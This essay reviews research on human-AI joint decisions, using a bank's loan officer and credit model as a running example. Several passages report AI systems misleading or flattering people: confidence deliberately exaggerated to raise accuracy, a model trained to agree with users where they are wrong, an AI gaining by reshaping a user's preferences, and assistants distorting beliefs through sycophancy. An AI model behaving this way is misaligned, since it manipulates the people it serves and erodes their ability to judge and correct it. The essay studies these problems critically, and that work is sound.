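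The endorsement condition adds the least, because anyone who signs a document already claims to endorse it. The ability to explain a decision is harder to fake, but people are good at finding reasons for decisions they never really made. An officer who signed a refusal without reading it could open the file when the applicant complains and write a respectable explanation in ten minutes.

### The price of admitting it

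Rules about disclosure can penalise the people who follow them. Ye describes interviews that Xiao and colleagues held in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit. Many were reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might see AI use as a sign of laziness or weak editorial rigour. When everyone hides their use, a newsroom can't work out which uses are harmless and which hand over editorial judgement. ICML's strict policy created a similar incentive to hide AI use, since a reviewer who admitted using a model risked a penalty that one who carefully paraphrased its output would escape.

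Companies face a version of this too. A Colorado bank that admits its model influenced a refusal must explain and review it, but may owe neither duty if it produces tidy notes of an independent review.

This is a good argument against punishing people merely for disclosing that they used AI, but a weaker one against requiring institutions to disclose their use to the people they have power over. When a journalist hides a translation tool, colleagues lose a chance to learn from it, whereas an applicant can't contest a score she doesn't know about. Ye suggests letting workers disclose AI use without automatically losing credit or facing a penalty. The bank could promise that much to an officer who admits she has stopped opening the files, and its obligations to the applicants would stay the same.

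Documentation can also become a formality. The bank could add a box to the form stating that the officer has reviewed the file for as long as necessary, and she would tick it as readily as she signs. She could just as easily produce a record of decisions against the model's advice by reversing a few recommendations at random. Ye warns that more detailed records can lead to surveillance and crude judgements about effort, and that workers may switch to private tools to avoid them. Such records may also defeat the purpose of buying the AI. Staney points out that employers bought screening tools so that recruiters could work faster, and that this speed now counts against them.

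These are reasons to rely less on statements that an officer writes about her own diligence. The bank could instead have her record a provisional verdict before she sees the model's recommendation. This takes some of the time the model was supposed to save, so the bank might do it only for a random sample of files. It would then have evidence that she had formed her own view, and could see how often the recommendation changed it. For other files, an auditor could ask her a week later to explain a refusal with the model's output hidden. A good answer would prove little, since she might have made it up on the spot, but if she couldn't say anything about a dozen refusals, that would be good evidence that she hadn't judged those files herself.

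## Accuracy of the joint decision as an alignment target

A loan officer who reads every file and can defend each decision may still make the bank's decisions worse. If the model is usually right and she overrules it on files where it was correct, she may deny loans to some applicants who should have received them.

AI researchers use *alignment* to mean getting an AI system to do what people want. A system's *alignment target* is whatever its developers try to align it to, such as the user's instructions. A credit model could meet most such targets and still contribute to bad decisions. It could do what the bank asked, report honest estimates and usually be right, but the outcome for the applicant also depends on when the loan officer follows it. One proposal is therefore to make the alignment target the accuracy of the decision that the person and the AI make together.

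### When a reviewer helps

Let a be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and r the share of its right answers that she spoils by overriding them. The final decision is right if she leaves a right answer alone or corrects a wrong one, so its accuracy is:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

This is higher than a, the accuracy of the AI alone, only if:

(1 − a)s > ar

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a better one, and the officer becomes less alert because it is so often right. These figures are illustrative:

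| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (a) | 90% | 95% |
| Errors she corrects (s) | 60% | 20% |
| Right answers she spoils (r) | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy after review | 91.5% | 91.25% |

When a bank employee reviews the old model's decisions on 1,000 files, she corrects 60 of its 100 errors but changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 15. The new model makes only 50 errors, but she corrects just 10 of them and changes about 48 right answers to wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions therefore falls slightly, from 91.5 to 91.25 per cent, even though the new model is better. If she had stayed alert and still corrected 60 per cent of the errors, accuracy would be 93.25 per cent, which is still below the 95 per cent the new model achieves alone.

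The condition can also be written as s/r > a/(1 − a). To meet it, the reviewer of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, and 99 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. People often fall well short. In the experiment where participants overrode 39 per cent of bad advice and 28 per cent of good advice, the ratio was 1.4 but needed to be above 3.

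Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove more general conditions and apply them to seven studies of clinicians. In each study, the clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. The counts from two of the studies give these figures:

| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
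| AI errors corrected | 66% | 42% |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 20% | 5% |
| Final decision | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a larger share of the AI's errors, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When an AI is usually right, people see many more correct answers they could wrongly change than errors they could fix.

The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians had started out at least slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the other four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts are at least as much evidence of stubbornness. In each of those four studies, clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis against right advice at least five times as often as they gave up a right one for wrong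 advice. This is a concern for a bank that has its officer record a provisional verdict before she sees the model's, because writing it down might make her reluctant to change it.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared human-AI combinations with people working alone, and also with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers. The effect size g can be read like the d in the blame studies, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

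| Combination compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 results, combinations beat both parties when the person was better alone (g = 0.46) but fell short of the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55 per cent on the reviews without the AI and 69 per cent with it, and on the birds they scored 81 per cent without it and 90 per cent with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

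The 2026 figures have some limitations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The −0.35 is based on only the 171 of 1,955 effect sizes that came with a test of the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly too demanding when the human and the AI perform similarly, because it picks the better of the two after the results are known. Still, the new analysis shows the same pattern as the old one, even though they share almost no studies.

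A person can improve on an AI only if she is right about some of the cases it gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found few such cases when they compared crowdworkers with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9 per cent of questions. Sending each question to whichever seemed more likely to be right raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. When people were shown the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes.

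The officer and the model may also rely on the same credit report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people neglect such overlap. An officer who neglects it treats the model's agreement as fully independent evidence and so counts the credit report twice.

Good design can make joint decisions more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages that supported it. They were 5.3 points more accurate and 26 per cent faster than the others. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though only by one to three points, which could be due to chance. A student can check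 a quoted payment date much faster than she can find it in 55 pages, but a loan officer has no such passage to check when a model estimates a 20 per cent chance of default.

### An AI that agrees and an AI that corrects

A developer who wants better joint decisions might train the AI to be right where people tend to go wrong. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that this can backfire, because people judge an AI partly by whether it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. If it contradicts them on those questions, even correctly, they trust it less and may ignore it when they need help. An AI that agrees with them keeps their trust but may leave their mistakes uncorrected.

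In their model of this behaviour, a person who feels sure follows her own judgement. When she feels unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the cases she is sure about. Suppose the loan officer is right about 55 per cent of the files she is unsure of. An AI that agrees with her on 60 per cent of the other files, and is right about 85 per cent of the unsure ones, would bring her accuracy on those to:

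0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 55% = 73%

The table compares it with two alternatives, again with illustrative figures:

| AI | Agrees where she is sure | Right where she is unsure | Her accuracy where unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to correct her | 60% | 85% | 73% |
| Built to agree with her | 95% | 65% | 64.5% |
| Switches between the two | 95% | 85% | 83.5% |

Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model generally can't be best at both reproducing people's judgements and giving the right answers. They therefore train one model for the first task, mainly on cases where people are confident, and another for the second, mainly on cases where people aren't. Because a person's confidence is hard to measure during each decision, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident in its own answer.

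The method was tested on pictures of everyday objects, which people identify easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
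| Switching system | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system raised joint accuracy by 6.0 points over the standard AI and by 4.2 points over the best single model. The AI trained to correct people was almost nine points less accurate on its own than the standard AI, but people made slightly more accurate decisions with it. A developer who compared those two AIs only on their own accuracy would have chosen the one that helped people less.

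However, the people in the last column were simulated. Amin and colleagues estimated their accuracy and confidence from a pilot study of 500 images, then simulated their responses to advice using the same model of trust that had inspired the method. In that model, people who feel sure never change their minds, but the AI in Jones and colleagues' experiment persuaded many confident students to abandon right answers. The gains therefore show what the method could achieve if people behave as the model predicts.

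The switching system was also 7.5 points more accurate without its simulated user, even though the researchers had stopped training the individual models early to leave room for a human contribution.

### The case for judging the pair

Joint accuracy has the advantage of measuring the decision that affects the applicant. The AI's recommendation helps or harms her only if the officer acts on it. Joint accuracy can also be measured wherever someone eventually learns the right answer. A hospital could compare the accuracy of its doctors, its AI and the two together on old scans, and find a problem that testing the AI alone would miss.

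Lending is a harder case. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that the measure depends on right answers that nobody has at the time of the decision. A bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so if it scored decisions by its loan records, its officers could improve their score by refusing more people. The bank could approve a random sample of applicants it would normally turn down and see who repays, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

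### When the AI does better alone

If joint accuracy is the only goal, the bank should remove the officer once she no longer improves it. That may not be bad for applicants, since fewer would be wrongly refused. But the bank could first try using her differently.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right 80 per cent of the time and everyone's errors are independent. The two people correct an AI error only if both are right, so the probability of a correction, s, is 0.8², or 0.64. They overturn a correct AI answer only if both are wrong, so the probability of that, r, is 0.2², or 0.04. The ratio of s to r is 16, compared with 4 for one person who ignores the AI, so the procedure improves on any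 AI that is less than about 94 per cent accurate.

In practice, people and AIs err on the same hard cases, so their errors are not independent. Berger and colleagues tested this procedure on ten existing datasets and found that it beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.5 points overall. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, that person adopted its advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. These averages imply that the procedure did about as well as the AI alone, while advised people did three or four points worse. The procedure also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

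Another reply is that average accuracy understates a reviewer's value when the model breaks down. The strength of this reply depends on how often that happens. In a normal week, the officer with the new model lowers accuracy by 3.75 percentage points. Suppose a data fault cut the model's accuracy to 60 per cent and she then corrected 60 per cent of its errors. She would raise accuracy by 21 points that week, but such faults would have to occur in about 15 per cent of weeks to offset the losses in normal weeks. She could probably detect the fault by checking only a sample of decisions, which would lower accuracy much less.

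The law may also require a person to be involved, and applicants may want someone who can answer for a refusal. These are good reasons to keep the officer, but they are separate from the accuracy of the joint decision.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Measuring joint accuracy also requires a prior standard for what counts as the right answer. A loan officer might override the model to approve an applicant with a 20 per cent chance of default. Her override is an error if the bank counts only its own money, but a correction if the bank also counts the harm of a wrongful refusal. The bank cannot determine which standard to use by measuring her accuracy.

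An average can also hide who bears the errors. In the earlier example, the officer who overruled the model for long-standing customers raised accuracy for qualified applicants from 80 to 90 per cent, but most of the remaining wrongful refusals were in group B. A bank that looked only at joint accuracy would consider this a success.

Ferrario and colleagues reply that joint accuracy should not be a stand-alone standard. They treat a record of outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone as one piece of evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable. Other evidence includes whether it predicts the right thing, how its errors are distributed across groups, and whether anyone monitors it. They would also consider the time and effort that the gain in accuracy requires. This is sensible, but it makes the target much less simple, because someone has to decide how much weight to give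 each piece of evidence.

### Raising accuracy by misleading the user

A developer can sometimes improve joint decisions by misleading the person who makes them. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people advice on tasks such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. The advice was more accurate than most participants and was presented with roughly honest confidence. When the researchers exaggerated that confidence, participants followed the advice more and their answers improved. In a follow-up with British participants on two of the tasks, the exaggeration raised final accuracy by 5.2 points.

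Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that exaggerating the model's confidence can mislead users, and say their method is not suitable for practical use. They also didn't study how people adapt over time. An officer who discovered that the model's "95 per cent" meant 80 might stop believing any of its figures. Until then, the exaggeration would make the model's mistakes more persuasive too, which would matter most if its accuracy fell. Exaggerating confidence is also incompatible with the calibrated trust that some doctors recommend.

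The switching system has a subtler version of the problem, because one of its models learns to agree with people where they are confident, even when they are wrong. Under the researchers' assumptions, the person would have ignored a correction, so agreeing does no harm to the decision at hand. But a real officer might have reconsidered, and she would probably take the agreement as evidence that she was right. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly accommodating AI can create false confidence in this way.

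There may be honest ways to get some of the same benefit. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes an explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez of why accurate confidence figures don't always help. The person may know something the AI doesn't, for example that an applicant has just found a secure job, so a figure that is right on average can be wrong for cases where she has that knowledge. A developer can allow for this by checking the AI's figures separately for cases where the person is confident and cases where she isn't. The bank could also require that any confidence the model displays match how often it has been right, and accept lower joint accuracy if that is the result.

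## Human goals and human judgement as alignment targets

If accuracy is all that matters, a bank has no reason to keep a loan officer who makes its decisions worse. Other proposals for an AI's alignment target start from the person. The AI could serve her goals, let her direct it, treat her and itself as parts of a larger agent, or adapt to her while she adapts to it. These proposals are mostly about assistants, robots and research tools, not lending.

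### Serving goals that only the person knows

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a machine who work towards the same goal, although only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world, s, and each other's actions, h and r. In every round they receive the same reward:

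R(s, h, r; θ)

θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only its possible values and how likely each one is. Since the robot's reward depends on θ, it can earn more by learning about θ. It doesn't take on her desires as its own, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more, either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. The robot would learn that she prefers paperclips, but not that the preference is slight, so it would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own two items, but a robot that understands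 the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

A loan officer could teach an AI in the same way, by explaining why she approved a borderline file. The AI could ask whether she would accept a few more defaults to avoid turning away good borrowers, since it can't learn that from any file.

*Assistance games* leave much for the designer to specify. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that designers must specify which rewards are likely instead of specifying the reward itself, and that they can't dictate how users will behave. Many people also don't know what they want until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) therefore models a person who is still learning her preferences while the robot tries to infer them from her requests. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change between rounds, which could describe an officer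 whose priorities differ between Monday and Friday.

### When the AI changes the goal it serves

The original definition treats θ as fixed, which is a serious problem if the AI's suggestions change what the person wants, as they can when people form their goals in conversation with it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this case by letting a person's preferences at each step depend on what the AI did at the step before.

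In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. By the third round the total is +100, so an AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment has a reason to convert him.

At the bank, a loan officer might start out wanting to give unusual applicants a second look but, after a year of confident recommendations from the AI, mainly want a short queue, which would make her easier to satisfy. If the vendor trains the AI on officers' satisfaction, the training may reward it for changing officers in this way, even if nobody planned it.

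Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences the AI should serve, and find a flaw in each. Six of them apply fairly directly to the officer:

| Goals the AI serves | Problem |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | The AI may change her in any way she approves of afterwards |
| Hers at the start | The AI holds her to views she may have good reason to drop |
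| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her to develop better ones |
| Those that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to choose them |
| Whatever every version of her prefers to having no AI | The AI may have to do nothing |

According to Carroll and colleagues, training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to the case in the second row, which may help explain why chatbots flatter. Making the AI plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, work immediately.

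The last row is their own proposal. For every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have, the AI's way of acting, π, must do at least as well in expectation as inaction:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ)

Pointing out a mistyped income would easily pass this test, but a recommendation about an applicant with a 20 per cent chance of default might not. A version of the officer who counts the harm of a wrongful refusal would approve the loan, and a version who counts only the bank's money would refuse it. Whichever she would have chosen by herself, persuading her to do the opposite makes one version worse off.

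Carroll and colleagues reply that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and that AI might do the same. That seems reasonable for a personal assistant. A bank can also write down its lending goals and change them openly at a meeting. Choosing the correct goals is awkward in Bob's case, but it is part of a bank manager's job. An AI that served the bank's goals would have less reason to influence the officer's preferences, but it would no longer be serving those preferences.

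### Leaving the person to steer

Another response is to use an AI that has no goals to impose. In 2023, some alignment researchers proposed this approach, which they called *cyborgism*. They wanted to speed up their own work without handing it to autonomous agents. They planned to use language models trained only to predict text, without the further training that keeps a chatbot on task. Such a model drifts off topic and gives a different answer each time. Cyborgists regard this as an advantage as long as a person directs the model.

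They often illustrate the idea with a writing tool called Loom. The model writes several continuations of a passage, the person keeps one, and the model writes several more from there. She can return to an earlier branch at any time. The model supplies the variety and, if all goes well, her preferences alone determine where the text ends up.

Critics objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person working with a model is still in control. The model also influences the direction of the text, because it determines which continuations the person sees. Recruiters are in a similar position when they choose only among candidates above an AI's cut-off. One critic expected that if things went wrong, the person and the model would pursue a goal that neither had started with. Some enthusiasts report that they stop noticing where their own thoughts end and the model's text begins, which makes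 them unreliable judges of who is in charge.

Changing the options a model offers a person would be a better test of who directs the decision than counting her choices. If she reaches a conclusion that meets her aim whichever passages the model offers, she is probably directing the decision. If her conclusion changes with the options, the model is directing it more than she thinks. Counting choices is a worse test because a choice that contributes little information can still decide the outcome. Someone who picks one of eight passages contributes at most three bits, however long the passages are, but a jury decides a case with a verdict of guilty or not guilty, which is at most one bit.

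The cyborgists accept that the question is crucial, and want a formal account of agency that would help to answer it. They also argue that a model without stable preferences has nothing to steer towards. This defence suits the models they had in mind better than today's assistants, which have had a lot of further training and often work as agents. The cyborgists also warned that people would be tempted to record the human's choices and automate them. At the bank, a log of every option the officer picked would be very good data for training a model to replace her.

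### How often people hand over their judgement

Cyborgism assumes a person who wants to steer, but many people ask the AI to steer. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in conversations with Claude. They consider a person disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Deferring to someone or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available, doesn't count by itself.

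A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. They took conversations from one week in December 2025 and had a small model filter out the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human graders, over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of theirs, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

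| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic found moderate or severe potential in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 1.2 per cent of those about business and finance, and fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. However, the study covered consumers' chats and did not examine employees making decisions about other people.

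The AI seldom had to pressure users, who asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. Claude often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and more rarely by inventing facts. Anthropic concludes that making models less flattering is necessary but won't be enough, because people give up their judgement voluntarily. This is a problem for an AI that infers people's goals from their requests, because it would reasonably conclude that they want a verdict.

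User feedback is an unreliable remedy because users tend to like conversations with disempowerment potential. Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but this is partly because expressions of regret counted as signs. Those who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This selection did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. A developer who wanted the AI to protect people's judgement would therefore have to reward that separately.

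### User autonomy in published specifications

Developers can state such an aim in the documents that describe how their models should behave, which they often use to generate training data, according to Sharma and colleagues. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the things the specification covers, together with following instructions, resolving conflicts and behaving safely. A version of the specification from early 2025 had a section on balancing user autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse. OpenAI intended this section to cover every reason for the model to refuse a request.

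In that section, autonomy mainly concerns what users can get the model to do, rather than whether they use their own judgement. An officer who asks for a verdict on every file and always gets one has plenty of autonomy in this sense, even if she never forms a view of her own.

The goals of alignment with human goals and with human judgement can also conflict. In Sharma and colleagues' test, a reply that avoided disempowering the user might decline to answer, ask for consent, or turn the question back to the user's own values. An officer with forty files to finish might find this insufferable, and reasonably so if she had asked a simple question. The bank has a better claim than the AI to insist on her judgement, because it pays her to exercise it and can give her the time to do so.

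### An agent made of agents

So far the officer and the AI have been two parties, one serving the other. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* starts from agents made up of other agents, as companies are made up of departments and states of citizens. Kulveit leads a research group that works on a mathematical understanding of systems made up of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*).

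Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. Following Dennett, he counts a group as a superagent if treating it as an agent helps to predict what it does. A superagent need not be powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society may be one, although it has little power over its members.

What is missing, in his view, is a mathematical theory of such systems, comparable to what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. He sets three requirements for it:

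- The whole and its parts must be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It must be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases in which the whole gains agency at its parts' expense.
- Its objects must be agents, with something like goals and beliefs.

The credit committee approved a loan that each member would have declined, so the theory would have to represent the committee as an agent with its own view, in the same terms as the manager, the officer and the AI. It would also have to allow agents at one level to have goals about agents at another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit sees promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience intended to express perception, action and goals all as kinds of belief. Above all, he hopes for a theory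 that can define precisely what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

One critic argues that a human mind is poorly modelled as a collection of agents, and expects the same to be true of advanced AI. The critic accepts that the parts of an AI system have different abilities and tendencies, but thinks calling them agents explains very little. This objection is weaker for a bank, whose officers are plainly agents, than for the pair of an officer and a credit-scoring model, because a model with fixed settings is hardly an agent.

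Kulveit expects the first AI with general human-level abilities to be composite in roughly the way a mind is. A critic doubted that complex systems need a single formal theory, since economists and psychologists manage with several partial ones. Kulveit answered that a formal specification of how values should develop would hold up better as AI becomes more intelligent.

Neither point shows that the parts are agents, but his own test could. An analyst could try to predict the bank's refusals by treating the officer and the model as one agent, and then by treating them separately. But as with the extended mind, the pair may look most unified when the officer has stopped thinking, and a theory on which this unity is good would be wrong. The requirement about gains at the parts' expense matters for this reason, and until someone meets it, developers have no formal definition of kindness to train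 an AI on.

### Adapting to each other

Most alignment methods change the AI and treat the person as fixed. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) propose that both should change. They point to chess, where a grandmaster working with a computer does best by learning from its strengths instead of copying its moves.

The co-alignment experiment used a game on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. One player moves but sees only the nine squares around it. The other sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, a collision subtracts 5, and each word of a message subtracts a small amount. In the co-alignment version, both players learn, develop a shared code and receive occasional guidance from a third program. In the comparison version, only the player that moves adapts.

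| | Both adapt | Only the AI adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Average steps | 53.8 | 59.7 |

No people took part in the experiment, and Li and Song acknowledge that the "human" who saw the map was another neural network with some random errors added. The comparison version also lacked the shared code and the guidance, so its lower score can't be attributed to a partner that didn't adapt. When Li and Song varied individual components, the best version won only 15.6 per cent of games, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

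Even with a convincing result, adapting people to an AI could hide a loss of control. Li and Song's overall alignment score is higher when the partners can predict each other and need few steps and messages. A loan officer who approves everything the AI recommends is perfectly predictable and needs few messages. The score also includes performance in unfamiliar conditions, where she would probably do badly, but that is only one of five components.

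Their safeguard is a budget for how far each partner may move from its original behaviour. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probability q of each action with the old probability p:

D = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose an officer used to override one recommendation in five and now overrides 3 per cent. The distance is:

0.03 ln(0.03/0.20) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.80) ≈ 0.13

An officer who went from 20 per cent to about 42 per cent would have moved just as far. The budget limits how much people change, whether they become more careful or less. It is also easier to enforce on a simulated person, because in a real bank the developer could only restrict what the AI does to the officer.

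*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests such a restriction, which it calls bounded influence. It limits how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total, compared with how they would have developed without it. In education, the comparison might be with a human tutor. The bank could compare officers who use the model with officers who learn from a senior colleague. The limit on the total matters more here, because an officer who gradually stops reading files may never change much in any one week.

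### What the loan officer gets, and what the applicant gets

For the loan officer, the four proposals lead to quite different software:

| Proposal | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Serve her goals | Learn from her decisions and explanations what she is trying to achieve, ask when unsure, and recommend accordingly |
| Leave her to steer | Offer several readings of the file, some favourable and some not, and let her develop one into a decision |
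| Treat the pair as an agent made of agents | Help the pair to act consistently without taking over her part in it |
| Adapt to each other | Learn which warnings she understands and acts on, while she learns what its signals mean |

The applicant is not part of the pair, and her interests count only indirectly in each arrangement. If the officer mainly wants to clear her queue, an AI that serves her goals perfectly will help her sign faster. If the officer steers, the applicant depends on the officer's conscience and on what the AI shows her. The AI could help by showing her how the bank has treated similar applicants. Kindness to subagents would protect the officer but not the applicant, who isn't a subagent of the pair or of the bank. Li and Song's game had nobody outside the pair to harm, so by its standard two partners who became very quick at agreeing on refusals could look like a success.

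Sharma and colleagues' measure has the same limit. It covers only harm to the user, so it would not detect a problem if an officer acted on her own values and treated applicants unfairly. They suggest that future research examine how people use AI to disempower others.

A designer could bring the applicant into the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the robot serves a group of people whose objectives may compete. But the AI would learn little about what the applicant wants, because she only fills in a form. It would also need to know how much her interests count. Take again an applicant with a 20 per cent chance of default, where a loan earns the bank 10 units if she repays and costs it 50 if she doesn't. By approving, the bank expects to lose:

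0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2

If refusing an applicant who would have repaid does them 10 units of harm, the expected harm of a refusal is 0.8 × 10 = 8 units. If we ignore the harm that an unaffordable loan can do to a borrower, the AI should recommend approval when a unit of harm to the applicant counts for more than a quarter as much as a unit of loss to the bank. The AI can't learn this weight from the officer's decisions, which show only how much she cares about applicants or how much the bank allows her to. The managers have to set it, within legal limits, before she opens the file.
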